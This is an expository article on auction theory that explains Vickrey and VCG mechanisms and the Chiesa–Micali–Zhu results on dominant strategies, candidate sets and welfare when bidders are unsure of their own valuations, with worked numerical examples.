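# Dominant-strategy auctions of indivisible items when bidders are unsure of their own values, and the welfare they lose

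## The allocation problem and what bidders know about their values

Auction theory studies how to sell things when the seller cannot observe what buyers would pay. In the simplest case, a seller has one indivisible item, such as a painting or a licence, and several bidders want it. Each bidder has a valuation, the amount of money the item is worth to her. Her utility is her valuation minus the price if she wins, and zero if she loses and pays nothing.

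Many sellers want revenue, but a government allocating licences may care more that each licence goes to whoever can make the most of it. The usual measure for that aim is social welfare, the sum of the winners' true valuations for what they receive. Payments cancel out because the seller gains what the winners pay. The maximum social welfare is the largest sum that any allocation could reach. For one item, this is the highest valuation among the bidders, so selling it to a bidder who values it at 60 when the highest valuation is 80 achieves three quarters of the maximum.

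Valuations are private, so the seller has to ask for them, and bidders may profit by lying. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the bidders' reports into an allocation and a payment for each bidder. When bidders know their own valuations exactly, long-established mechanisms make truthful reporting each bidder's best strategy and also maximize social welfare. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Approximate Valuations*, found that when bidders are even slightly unsure of their valuations, this kind of mechanism for a single item can guarantee little more social welfare than giving the item to a randomly chosen bidder, if the range of possible values is wide enough.

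### One pricing rule in three settings

William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *The VCG Mechanism*, lecture notes by Singh and de Raaij (2026), gives a minimal example of this second-price mechanism. One bidder values the item at 7 and the other at 3. If both bid their values, the first wins, pays 3 and gets a utility of 4. Social welfare is 7, the maximum possible.

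Bidding her value of 7 is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever her rivals do. Her bid determines only whether she buys at the price set by the highest rival bid, and she wants to buy exactly when that price is below 7. If she bids 5 instead, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between 5 and 7. At 6, for example, she loses an item she could have bought at a gain of 1. If she bids 9, the outcome changes only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 9. At 8, for example, she wins but pays 1 more than the item is worth to her.

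In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid. A bidder therefore wants to bid just enough to beat the runner-up, and has to guess what the others will do. Vickrey considered the removal of this guesswork one of the main advantages of his rule, because a bidder could put all her effort into working out what the item is worth to her. He assumed that she would succeed in working this out.

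With several identical units for sale, and bidders who each want only one, the same logic leads to a single price for all winners equal to the highest losing bid. Vickrey warned that this breaks down once a bidder wants two or more. Take two units and three bidders:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Beth | 7 | 2 |
| Cora | 4 | 0 |

The two highest values are Ann's 10 and Beth's 7, so each should get one unit. The highest losing bid is Ann's own bid of 6. By understating her value for a second unit, she could lower the price to 4 and still win her first.

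The Vickrey mechanism removes the temptation by charging each winner the loss her presence causes the others. Without Ann, Beth and Cora would take one unit each, for a welfare of 11. With Ann there, they get 7, so Ann pays the difference, 4. Without Beth, Ann would take both units and get 16, compared with the 10 she gets now, so Beth pays 6. Ann's report about a second unit no longer affects what she pays.

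When the items differ from one another, a valuation has to cover combinations. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, let a valuation assign any non-negative amount to every bundle of items, and zero to the empty bundle. With ten items that already makes 1,023 separate amounts per bidder. The payment rule stays the same, and in this general form it carries the names of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, or VCG for short. An example from the lectures of Nisarg Shah at the University of Toronto has two game consoles and four bidders, who we can suppose want one console each:

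| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Bidder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| PS4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Bidder 3 values the Xbox most, but the best allocation gives her the PS4 and gives bidder 4 the Xbox, for a welfare of 6 + 7 = 13. Bidder 3 pays 4, because the others could reach 11 without her (the Xbox to bidder 4, the PS4 to bidder 1) but get 7 with her. Bidder 4 pays 6, because the others could reach 12 without her but get 6 with her. Bidder 3's utility is therefore 2 and bidder 4's is 1.

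One short proof covers all three settings. A bidder's payment is the most welfare the others could have had without her, minus the welfare the others get in the chosen allocation. Subtract that payment from her own value, rearrange, and her utility comes out as

(everyone's welfare in the chosen allocation) − (the others' best welfare without her).

Her report does not affect the second term. If she reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises the first term, so a false report cannot make it larger. She therefore reports truthfully, as does every other bidder, and the mechanism uses their true valuations to choose an allocation that maximises social welfare.

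### Bidders who are unsure of their own values

The proof assumes that each bidder knows her own valuation. In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2018) ask whether anyone can really be sure that an item is worth exactly $17,975 to her and not $18,001. In their main example, a firm bids for an exclusive licence to manufacture solar panels in the United States for 25 years. Even if the firm knew future demand precisely, it could not be sure what the licence was worth, because that would also depend on whether its research lowers production costs, which nobody can predict.

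Other cases are more ordinary. A firm asks several employees what an item is worth to it and gets several answers. In *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015) suggest that a bidder faced with a novel good might hire independent experts, trusting that at least one will be right, and get a different probability distribution for her value from each. In their 2011 paper, a buyer at a yard sale knows exactly what a large piece of furniture is worth to her, but it would be illegal to carry it home on the roof of her car, and she may be fined. She could estimate the odds from the traffic and the time of day, or she could decide that the estimate is not worth the trouble and leave it at two possible values, one with the fine and one without.

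A bidder's uncertainty about her value causes no difficulty if she has a single probability distribution over it and is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain. If the item is equally likely to turn out to be worth 80 or 120, she can treat it as worth exactly 100, and the second-price mechanism works as before, with 100 as her honest bid. Difficulty arises when she has several distributions and no grounds for choosing among them.

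Suppose three experts advise a bidder on an item's value to her. The first says it is 80 or 120 with equal probability. The second says it is 60 with probability 1/4 and 100 with probability 3/4. The third is certain it is 110. Her information is a set of three distributions, which simplifies considerably in a few steps.

1. Fix any outcome she might face, in which she wins with probability *q* and pays *p* on average. If her value is *v*, her expected utility is *qv − p*.
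2. Now let *v* be random and follow one expert's distribution. Because the expression is linear in *v*, its average is *q* times the mean of *v*, minus *p*. The spread of the distribution has dropped out.
3. The same holds for each expert. Whatever she is choosing between, the three reports affect her choice only through their means: 100, 90 and 110.

Her information therefore amounts to the set {90, 100, 110}. This is her candidate set, the valuations she considers possible for herself. She knows that one of them is the true one, but nothing more about which. After this reduction, her "true" valuation is the mean of whichever distribution was correct, so the set does not include 60 or 120, the lowest and highest values her experts mentioned.

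The same reduction works for several units or several items, with one mean for each unit or each bundle. Besides risk-neutrality, it requires that the bidders' true valuations be uncorrelated and that any average of possible valuations also be a possible valuation, so that a bidder's means form a valuation the bidder could have. The second condition holds in the auctions described here. For example, if every valuation in a group gives diminishing values to further units, so does their average.

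Candidate sets can represent many kinds of partial knowledge. If a bidder thinks her value is either 90 or 110 but has no view of the odds, the set contains every mean from 90 to 110. If she thinks 90 is more likely, it contains only the means in the lower half, from 90 to 100. If two experts are each certain, one of 90 and the other of 110, the set contains only those two values. Candidate sets can also represent bounds on probabilities. In the 2011 paper, Chiesa and colleagues consider a bidder who knows the probability of each possible value to within 10 per cent of some estimate, so her mean must lie within 10 per cent of the estimated mean.

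### Preferences with gaps

Suppose a bidder whose candidate values run from 90 to 110 can buy the item at a fixed price. At 85, she would gain between 5 and 25, so she prefers to buy. At 115, she would lose on every candidate value, so she prefers to walk away. At 100, buying could bring anything from a loss of 10 to a gain of 10, so neither choice is better on all candidate values.

In the model of Chiesa and his co-authors, a bidder prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good under every candidate valuation and strictly better under some. She is indifferent if the two are equally good under every candidate. If each is better under some candidate, she cannot rank them, so economists call her preferences incomplete.

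The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. According to a review of Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Knight built a theory of profit on this distinction, in which the entrepreneur's function is to take on investments whose outcome is uncertain. Bewley formalized the distinction in *Knightian Decision Theory*, the 1986 discussion paper on which that article was based. He dropped the standard axiom that a decision-maker can rank any two options, and he assumed inertia, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it.

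Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she does not buy at 100 if not owning the item is the status quo. The auction papers use his incomplete preferences but not inertia, so they do not predict what she does at that price. One could instead assume that she judges every option by its worst case (maxmin preferences), which would again give her a single number to bid, but this is a different assumption about people and leads to different results.

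### How wide is a candidate set?

No mechanism can be expected to do well if bidders know almost nothing about their values, so any welfare guarantee has to depend on how much they know. The papers call the width of the candidate sets the inaccuracy, δ, and measure it in two ways.

For a single item *Knightian Auctions* uses a fraction of the value:

δ = (max − min) / (max + min),

where max and min are the highest and lowest candidates. For the set from 90 to 110 this gives 20/200 = 0.1. In other words, the bidder knows her value to within 10 per cent either side of the midpoint, 100. The solar firm's inaccuracy, Chiesa and colleagues reckon, could easily exceed 0.5, and at 0.5 the highest candidate is already three times the lowest.

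For identical units, the 2015 paper defines δ as an amount of money that is an upper limit on max − min for each unit separately. A bidder who values every unit at somewhere from 90 to 110 has δ = 20, even though the value of ten units together could range from 900 to 1,100. For different items, the 2014 paper applies the same money limit to each bundle.

The measures are easy to confuse because the fraction corresponds to half the width of the set and the sum of money to the full width. They also behave differently as prices rise. The sets from 90 to 110 and from 990 to 1,010 both have a money width of 20, but the fractional inaccuracy is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With either measure, an auction's δ has to cover its least certain bidder.

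### The adversary and the designer

Suppose two bidders both have the candidate set from 90 to 110, and the seller gives the item to the first. If the first bidder's true value is 110 and the second's is 90, the allocation is optimal. If the values are reversed, it achieves 90 out of a possible 110, or about 82 per cent. Because there are no probabilities to average over, mechanisms are judged in these papers by their worst case, which is described as a game against an adversary ("the devil", in *Knightian Auctions*).

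The seller announces the mechanism. Each bidder knows her own candidate set and nothing about anybody else's. The adversary, who knows the mechanism and all the sets, secretly picks a true valuation for each bidder from her set, with the aim of making the mechanism look as bad as possible. The bidders then choose their reports, going by their sets alone; a bidder may discover her true value after the auction, or never. The mechanism picks a winner, possibly by lot. For one item, the score is

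the winner's true value (on average, if chance plays a part) ÷ the highest true value.

The welfare guarantee is the lowest score that the adversary can force. When widths are measured in money, the guarantee is more naturally stated as a shortfall, the largest amount by which social welfare can fall below the maximum. In both forms, it also depends on how bidders choose among reports that seem reasonable, so it requires a definition of rational bidding under this uncertainty.

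The model lets an adversary choose the bidders' true valuations, which is a worst-case assumption rather than a realistic one. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2011), who present the first version of the model in *Mechanism Design with Approximate Player Types*, defend the assumption as cautious. They may be able to prove less, but what they prove will also hold in less adverse settings. This is a good defence of a positive result, since a mechanism that secures 80 per cent of the maximum welfare against an adversary secures at least that much when the values are random. It is a weaker defence of a negative result, because a proof that no mechanism can guarantee more than some fraction shows only that each mechanism has a bad case, which might be rare.

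In much of auction theory, the seller, or whoever designs the mechanism, knows the probability distribution from which the bidders' valuations are drawn. In *Knightian Auctions*, the designer knows only the number of bidders, an upper bound *B* on their valuations (which are whole numbers from 0 to *B*), and δ. The second-price mechanism uses neither *B* nor δ, but a more sophisticated mechanism might. The designer doesn't know the candidate sets and can learn about them only from what the bidders choose to report.

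## Defining a dominant strategy for a bidder with several possible values

A bidder who knows that an item is worth 7 to her needs a bid that does well whatever her rivals do. If she knows only that it is worth 4, 7 or 21, the bid also has to do well whichever of those values is correct.

Game theorists distinguish three grades of dominance for players who know their payoffs. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines them by comparing two strategies across everything the other players might do. One strategy strictly dominates another if it is always better, weakly dominates it if it is never worse and sometimes better, and very weakly dominates it if it is never worse. A strategy is strictly, weakly or very weakly dominant if it dominates all the player's other strategies in that sense. In the second-price auction, bidding one's exact value is weakly dominant, as the earlier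 comparison of bids of 7 and 5 showed.

### Dominance over a candidate set

In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa and colleagues extend the two weaker grades to bidders with candidate sets. Let *K* be a bidder's candidate set and θ a valuation in it. Let *t* be a list of strategies, one for each opponent, and let *u*(θ, *s*, *t*) be her expected utility if her true valuation is θ, she plays *s* and her opponents play *t*. Then *s* very-weakly dominates *s′* relative to *K* if

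*u*(θ, *s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(θ, *s′*, *t*) for every θ in *K* and every *t*.

In other words, *s* gives her at least as much as *s′* whichever candidate is her true valuation and whatever her opponents do. For weak dominance, *s* must also satisfy

*u*(θ, *s*, *t*) > *u*(θ, *s′*, *t*) for some θ in *K* and some *t*.

So *s* must give her strictly more for at least one candidate and at least one thing her opponents might do. The expectation is only over random choices made by the mechanism or the bidders, not over the candidates or which strategies the opponents choose. If *K* contains a single valuation, both definitions reduce to the textbook ones.

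A very-weakly dominant strategy very-weakly dominates every other strategy the bidder has. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy, and no lottery over strategies, weakly dominates it. The second definition needs weak dominance, the stricter notion, because two strategies that always lead to the same result very-weakly dominate each other. If very-weak dominance were enough to exclude a strategy, both would be excluded, and the bidder might have no undominated strategy.

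Both definitions set a condition that must hold for every candidate value, because the model's preferences are incomplete. In *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021) similarly require truthful reporting to give the highest expected utility under every belief in a set. They trace this requirement to Bewley's theory but also offer two other readings. The designer may not know how people cope with uncertainty and may want a mechanism that works regardless, or the "agent" may be a group whose members hold different beliefs and act only when they all agree. In the case of candidate values, the group could be a firm's board whose members each believe a licence has a different value. A bid is very-weakly dominant for the firm only if no member would ever prefer a different one.

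The interpretation based on unknown attitudes also applies here. If *s* is at least as good as *s′* under every candidate value, its worst case is at least as good as that of *s′*, so a bidder with maxmin preferences would weakly prefer *s*. A strategy that is dominant in this demanding sense therefore also suits bidders with complete preferences.

In the model of Lopomo and colleagues, however, a bidder knows her own type (her private information) and is unsure about something else, such as her rivals' types. She still has a dominant strategy in a second-price auction under that kind of uncertainty, but not when she is unsure of her own value.

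### Where to ask for a strict gain

The strict part of weak dominance could have been more demanding. Chiesa and colleagues consider three other ways of combining "every" and "some", and reject them all:

| *s* must be strictly better for | Objection |
|---|---|
| every candidate, against every list of opponents' strategies | Does not reduce to ordinary weak dominance when the bidder knows her value |
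| some candidate, against every list of opponents' strategies | The same |
| every candidate, each against some list of opponents' strategies | Keeps strategies that the bidder has good reason to discard |

The bids of 7 and 5 illustrate the objection to the conditions in the first two rows. For a bidder who knows her value is 7, bidding 7 is strictly better than bidding 5 against some rival bids but not all, so under either condition 7 would not weakly dominate 5.

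For the last row, take a bidder with candidate values 90 and 110 who can buy at a fixed price of 90. If her value is 110, buying gains her 20. If it is 90, she gains nothing whether she buys or refuses. She therefore has no reason to refuse. But the condition in the last row also requires a strict gain at 90, so refusing would count as undominated. Since *s* is already known to be no worse, being strictly better at one candidate value should be enough for it to dominate.

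### Why the weakest grade gives the strongest impossibility

Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that very weak domination is generally considered the least important of the three grades, because two equivalent strategies very weakly dominate each other. But it is the most useful grade for proving impossibility results. Every strictly dominant strategy is weakly dominant, and every weakly dominant strategy is very weakly dominant, so the mechanisms that offer bidders a very weakly dominant strategy include all those that offer either of the stricter kinds. A proof that none of these mechanisms can guarantee good social welfare would therefore apply to all three grades.

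An impossibility proved only for weak dominance would not rule out mechanisms in which lying never helps a bidder but some lies never hurt either.

For positive results the preference reverses, because a designer who wants to predict behaviour needs bidders to have a reason to avoid bad reports. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, start from mechanisms in which truthful reporting is weakly dominant for bidders who know their values, and ask which reports bidders with candidate sets would rule out. They require that, for every false report, the truth does strictly better against some combination of opponents' reports. Without this requirement, the result would have to cover a mechanism that ignores all reports, which gives a bidder no reason to rule out any of them.

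### The second-price auction with three possible values

Suppose a bidder's candidate set is {4, 7, 21}, an example from the 2015 paper by Chiesa and colleagues, that bids can be any amount of money, and that the highest rival bid is 8. If she bids 7, she loses the auction and gets nothing. If she bids 9, she wins and pays 8, so she gains 13 if the item is worth 21 but loses 4 if it is worth 4. Each bid is better for one of these two values, so neither dominates the other.

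The same happens with any two different bids from 4 to 21. Call the lower one *b* and the higher one *c*, and let the highest rival bid be some amount *r* strictly between them:

| | True value 4 | True value 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid *b* (loses) | 0 | 0 |
| Bid *c* (wins and pays *r*) | 4 − *r*, a loss | 21 − *r*, a gain |

The entries in the bottom row have these signs because *r* is above *b*, which is at least 4, and below *c*, which is at most 21. The same rival bid therefore gives both counterexamples, since *b* is the better bid at the lowest candidate value and *c* is the better bid at the highest.

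Bids outside the range are not dominant either. If she bids 2 and the highest rival bid is 3, she misses an item worth at least 4 that a bid of 4 would have won for 3. If she bids 25 and the highest rival bid is 23, she pays 23 for something worth at most 21. So no bid is dominant. Randomising does not help, because against a rival bid of 8, a dominant random bid would have to win for certain if her value is 21 and lose for certain if it is 4.

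The argument does not depend on the middle candidate or on the width of the set. It also applies to a bidder who cannot tell whether her value is $17,975 or $18,001. A bidder with any two distinct candidates has no dominant strategy, although if the set is narrow, her choice among the remaining bids matters little. Chiesa and colleagues point out that in the earlier example the remaining bids include 9, which is not one of her candidates. A bidder with maxmin preferences would avoid the difficulty and bid 4.

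### Mechanisms that remain truthful

Some mechanisms still have dominant strategies. The simplest gives the item for free to a bidder chosen at random, regardless of the reports. With *n* bidders, one whose true value is θ has an expected utility of θ/*n*. Reporting her candidate set truthfully is never worse than lying, so it is very-weakly dominant, but it is also never better, so it is not weakly dominant. With several identical units, the mechanism can give all of them to one random bidder.

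A posted price uses slightly more information. The seller offers a bidder the item at a price *p* that does not depend on anything she says, and she accepts or refuses. Accepting gives her θ − *p* and refusing gives her 0. Accepting is very-weakly dominant if every candidate is at least *p*, and refusing is very-weakly dominant if every candidate is at most *p*, as with the earlier bidder facing fixed prices of 85, 100 and 115. If some candidates are above *p* and others are below it, neither action is dominant.

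A posted price is therefore a dominant-strategy mechanism only if none of the bidder's possible candidate sets contains values on both sides of the price. For example, a seller of old cameras might know that each customer is either a hobbyist, with a candidate set from 40 to 60, or a dealer, with a set from 90 to 110. A price of 75 works, because every dealer accepts and every hobbyist refuses. At a price of 100, a dealer has no dominant choice, because the camera could be worth more or less than that to the dealer.

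The seller could not fix the problem with the price of 100 by asking the dealer for her candidate set and deciding for her. If the mechanism sells to her, she would have done better to pose as a hobbyist if her true value is 90. If it doesn't sell to her, but another report would have got her the camera at 100, she would have done better to make that report if her true value is 110.

The condition is hard to meet when the possible sets overlap. Suppose a bidder's set could run from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4, and so on up to some highest value. Every price strictly between 0 and that highest value falls inside at least one set. That leaves only prices that everyone accepts or that everyone can safely refuse, and the seller learns nothing from either.

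The second-price auction fails for the same reason. A bidder effectively faces a posted price equal to the highest rival bid, except that she has to bid before she sees it. Since rivals may bid anything, the price may fall between her lowest and highest candidate values.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, view posted prices more favourably, but for a different kind of uncertainty. Each bidder starts with a single known probability distribution for her own value and can pay to learn more. The auctioneer approaches bidders one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it price, and the first to accept gets the item. Each bidder faces the same decision whatever the others have done: accept, refuse, or pay to investigate first. She can work out the best choice from her distribution, so she always has a dominant strategy.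 In a second-price auction, by contrast, whether investigating is worth paying for depends on the rivals' bids.

They also show that, in some settings of this kind, dominant-strategy auctions that use no lotteries and charge losers nothing can produce only the outcomes that such sequences of offers produce. The positive half of the result requires the bidder to have a single distribution. If she has only a candidate set and the price falls inside it, she has no probabilities with which to weigh a possible loss against a possible gain.

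### The revelation principle

Besides posted prices and random assignment, a designer could use unusual questions, several rounds or elaborate lotteries. A proof that none of these designs works well has to cover them all at once. The revelation principle makes this possible by showing that any dominant-strategy mechanism has an equivalent that only asks each bidder for her candidate set. The version in the appendix to the 2015 paper by Chiesa and colleagues also covers mechanisms with a weaker property, an ex-post Nash equilibrium.

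Suppose each bidder *i* has a plan *s*ᵢ, which specifies what she does in mechanism *M* for each candidate set she might have. The plans form an ex-post Nash equilibrium if, for every combination of candidate sets, every bidder *i*, every alternative action *a* and every valuation θ in her set *K*ᵢ,

*u*(θ, *s*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ), the others' planned actions) ≥ *u*(θ, *a*, the others' planned actions).

In an ex-post Nash equilibrium, a bidder can do no better than follow her plan if the others follow theirs, whatever their candidate sets are and whichever of her own candidates is true. It is called "ex post" because she would have no regrets even if she learned all of this after the auction. A dominant strategy has to be best against anything the others might do, including departures from their plans. If every bidder has a dominant strategy, those strategies therefore form an ex-post Nash equilibrium,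 but the strategies in an ex-post Nash equilibrium need not be dominant.

A strategy can be part of an ex-post Nash equilibrium without being dominant. Suppose two bidders each say "yes" or "no", and the seller tosses a coin for the item and fines both bidders 1 if their answers differ. It is an ex-post Nash equilibrium for both to always say "yes", because a bidder who switched would only incur a fine. But saying "yes" is not dominant, because a bidder whose rival says "no" avoids the fine by also saying "no".

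By the revelation principle, every mechanism *M* with an ex-post Nash equilibrium has a truthful counterpart *M′*. This mechanism asks each bidder for her candidate set and, when bidders answer truthfully, produces the same outcomes as *M* does in equilibrium. "Truthful" means that, whatever a bidder's candidate set is, reporting it is at least as good for her as reporting any other possible set, regardless of which sets the others report and which of her candidates is true.

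The proof constructs *M′* and then checks it:

1. Let *M′* collect a reported set from each bidder, look up what her plan prescribes for that set, and run *M* with those actions.
2. Take a bidder whose true set is *K*ᵢ, and let the others report any sets they like, true or false. *M′* plays the planned actions for the sets they report.
3. If she reports *K*ᵢ, then *M′* plays *s*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ) for her. If she reports some other set *L*, it plays *s*ᵢ(*L*).
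4. But *s*ᵢ(*L*) was open to her in *M* all along. By the equilibrium condition, it gives her no more than *s*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ) under any candidate in *K*ᵢ. If *s*ᵢ(*L*) is a lottery over actions, the condition holds for each action and therefore for their average.

Reporting *K*ᵢ is therefore very-weakly dominant. The construction turns an equilibrium into dominance because opponents can no longer depart from their plans. They can lie about their sets, but *M′* still plays the action that the plan prescribes for the reported set, and the equilibrium condition covers every combination of such actions. In the yes-or-no game, *M′* answers "yes" for both bidders whatever sets they report and then tosses the coin, so the assignment is random.

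### Why no richer report would help

The candidate set already takes account of everything a bidder believes about her value, including any view about which candidates are more likely. A designer therefore has no reason to expect a better result from asking for more information, such as the odds she attaches to each candidate or the full reports of her experts.

The three experts described earlier left one bidder with the set {90, 100, 110}. Another bidder might have the same set because each of her experts was certain of a different one of those values. Although the two bidders heard very different things, every option in every mechanism gives them the same expected utility under corresponding candidates, so a strategy that is dominant for one is dominant for the other. The revelation principle applies whatever bidders are asked in *M*. If *M* has several rounds, a strategy is a complete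 set of instructions for all of them, and *M′* can carry out those instructions for the bidder.

This reasoning depends on bidders not learning more about their own values during the auction. In Thompson and Leyton-Brown's model they can learn more, at a cost, and whether it is worth doing may depend on what the auction has revealed so far. A single report at the start is then not enough. Thompson and Leyton-Brown recover a revelation principle by using mechanisms that tell each bidder when to investigate and then have her report what she found. They consider such mechanisms useful for proofs but impractical, because the designer would have to know exactly how every bidder investigates and what it costs her. If candidate sets stay fixed throughout the auction, one round is enough.

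The principle also has no force for bidders who merely avoid dominated strategies, so results about them have to deal with arbitrary mechanisms directly.

For dominant strategies, then, the only remaining question is how a mechanism can use the sets it collects. Truthful reporting is not dominant in a second-price auction where the mechanism bids the midpoint of each reported set, even though a bidder can report everything she knows. If she truthfully reports {4, 7, 21}, the mechanism bids 12.5 for her. She loses if the highest rival bid is 15, but if her true value is 21, she could have gained 6 by reporting a set with a midpoint above 15. How far any other rule can respond to the reports without creating an incentive to misreport depends on how the possible candidate sets overlap.

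## Finding out which reports a truthful mechanism can respond to

If her rivals' reports are fixed in a single-item auction, each candidate set a bidder might report gives her a probability *q* of winning and an expected price *p*. Her expected utility is *qv − p* if her true value is *v*. Plotted against *v*, each report therefore gives a straight line with slope *q*. A higher probability of winning makes the line steeper, and a higher expected price moves it down.

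A truthful mechanism in effect offers the bidder a menu, as *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) explains for auctions with exactly known values. Her rivals' reports determine the options and their prices, and her own report only selects one of them. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) treats a posted price as a menu with two options, accept or refuse. If the bidder knows her value, the mechanism has to select the option whose line is highest at that value, but if she has a set of candidate values, it has to find one option whose line is at least as high as all the others at every candidate.

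### Two reports with values in common

Suppose a bidder's candidate set could be [8, 12], meaning all values from 8 to 12, or [10, 14]. The seller would like the second report to win more often. Say the report [8, 12] wins half the time at an expected price of 4, and the report [10, 14] wins for certain. The seller still has to choose a price for the second report. The table gives the bidder's expected utility for two true values that lie in both sets:

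| Report | True value 10 | True value 12 |
|---|---|---|
| [8, 12]: wins half the time, expected price 4 | 1 | 2 |
| [10, 14]: wins for certain, price 9 | 1 | 3 |
| [10, 14]: wins for certain, price 9.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| [10, 14]: wins for certain, price 10 | 0 | 2 |

At a price of 9, a bidder with the set [8, 12] gains by lying if her true value is 12, because she gets 3 instead of 2. At a price of 10, a bidder with the set [10, 14] gains by lying if her true value is 10, because she gets 1 instead of 0. At 9.50, both bidders have a reason to lie. Prices below 9 make the first problem worse and prices above 10 make the second worse, so no price works.

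The same thing happens with any probabilities and prices. If 10 is in both sets, the line for [8, 12] has to be at least as high at 10 as the line for [10, 14], since otherwise a bidder with the first set might gain by reporting the second. The reverse also has to hold, for a bidder with the second set. The two lines therefore meet at 10, and for the same reason they meet at 12:

10*q* − *p* = 10*q′* − *p′*

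12*q* − *p* = 12*q′* − *p′*

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2*q* = 2*q′*, so the bidder wins equally often with either report and therefore pays the same. Geometrically, two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line.

The designer has more choice when bidders know their values exactly. Suppose one possible bidder knows that her value is 10 and another knows that hers is 12. Neither should be able to gain by reporting the other's value. Adding these two conditions gives 2(*q′* − *q*) ≥ 0, where *q* and *q′* are the probabilities of winning after reporting 10 and 12. A higher value must therefore win at least as often as a lower one. Descriptions of truthful mechanisms usually start with this condition, as in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (2024). The second-price auction satisfies it while always favouring the higher value.

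With the overlapping sets, however, the bidder who reports [8, 12] may have a true value of 12, and the bidder who reports [10, 14] may have a true value of 10. Adding the conditions for that case gives 2(*q* − *q′*) ≥ 0, the opposite inequality. Chiesa and colleagues prove the single-item result in *Knightian Auctions* by combining two opposite inequalities of this kind.

### Sets that meet at a single value

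The sets [1, 2] and [2, 3] have only the value 2 in common. Their lines must meet there but can have different slopes, so a mechanism can treat the two reports differently, as a posted price of 2 does. A bidder with the set [1, 2] can safely refuse, which gives her a flat line at zero. A bidder with the set [2, 3] can safely accept, which gives her the line *v* − 2. The flat line is higher below 2 and the sloping line is higher above 2, so each bidder's line is at least as high as the other at every value in her set.

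The designer can also use lotteries. If the report [1, 2] wins with probability *q* at an expected price *p*, then [2, 3] can win with a higher probability *q′* as long as its expected price is *p* + 2(*q′* − *q*), so the bidder pays for the extra chance of winning at a rate of 2 for a whole item. At any other rate, the payoff lines for the two reports would not meet at a value of 2, and a bidder with one of these intervals might gain by lying.

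Adding one more possible set can remove this freedom. Suppose the bidder's set could also be [1.5, 2.5]. This set shares the values from 1.5 to 2 with [1, 2] and the values from 2 to 2.5 with [2, 3], so its line must coincide with both of theirs, and all three reports must have the same outcome.

### Chains of overlapping sets

In the 2015 paper, Chiesa and colleagues define two relations between a bidder's possible candidate sets. For a single item, two sets are adjacent if they have at least two values in common. Two sets are connected if a chain of possible sets, each adjacent to the next, leads from one to the other.

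Their example is the chain [1, 3], [2, 4], [3, 5]. The first and last sets share only the value 3, so they are not adjacent. If they were the only possible sets, a posted price of 3 would separate them. But each is adjacent to [2, 4], so they are connected.

At a price of 3, a bidder with the set [2, 4] would like to refuse if her value is below 3 and accept if it is above 3. Her utility as a function of her value would then be flat up to 3 and rise from there. No report can give her that, because she has to choose one before she knows her value, and every report gives a straight line. Truthfulness would require her line to coincide with the flat line of the report [1, 3] from 2 to 3 and with the rising line of the report [3, 5] from 3 to 4. The mechanism can satisfy both requirements only if those two reports have the same line.

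This matters even if the bidder does not have the set [2, 4], because the designer has to decide in advance what would happen if she reported it, and no decision is compatible with treating [1, 3] and [3, 5] differently. Long chains are as restrictive as short ones because adjacent reports have exactly the same winning probability and expected price, so differences cannot build up along the chain.

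### Sorting the possible reports into groups

A designer who wants to know what a truthful mechanism for one item can respond to can work through the following steps for each bidder:

1. List every candidate set that the bidder might have.
2. Link any two sets that have at least two values in common.
3. Put sets in the same group if a path of links joins them.
4. Treat each group as one report, with one winning probability and one expected price for each combination of the rivals' reports.

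Suppose a bidder's possible sets are [10, 14], [12, 18], [17, 20], [20, 26] and [24, 30]. The first three form a chain, and so do the last two. The designer does not link [17, 20] to [20, 26] because they share only the value 20. A mechanism can distinguish values of at most 20 from values of at least 20, for example by offering her the item at 20, but it cannot use anything else she knows. If [19, 21] were also possible, the two chains would merge and the mechanism could not respond to her report.

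Step 2 can miss some links when sets have gaps. The sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} have no value in common, but a truthful mechanism must still treat them alike. For a bidder whose set is {1, 3}, reporting it must give at least as high a payoff as reporting {2, 4} when her value is 1 or 3. Her payoff from each report is a straight line in her value, so the same holds at 2. By the same reasoning, reporting {2, 4} must give at least as high a payoff as reporting {1, 3} at 2 and 4, and therefore at 3. The two lines meet at 2 and 3, so they are the same line.

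Lopomo and colleagues likewise observe that a mechanism that is truthful under every belief in a set is also truthful under every average of those beliefs. Two types of agent with no beliefs in common can therefore face the same restrictions as if they shared some. For the same reason, the designer should fill in any gaps in candidate sets before comparing them.

A bidder who knows that her value is 11 has the set {11}, which shares only one value with [10, 12]. The lines for the two reports must meet at 11, and the line for {11} must not be higher than the line for [10, 12] at 10 or at 12. If the slopes differed, the line for {11} would be higher at one of those two values, so again the lines coincide.

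These cases lead to a more exact test for step 2, which links two sets unless all the values in one are at or below all the values in the other. The resulting groups line up from low to high, and a posted price at the boundary between two neighbouring groups separates them. A truthful mechanism can therefore determine which group a bidder's set belongs to, but nothing more about the set.

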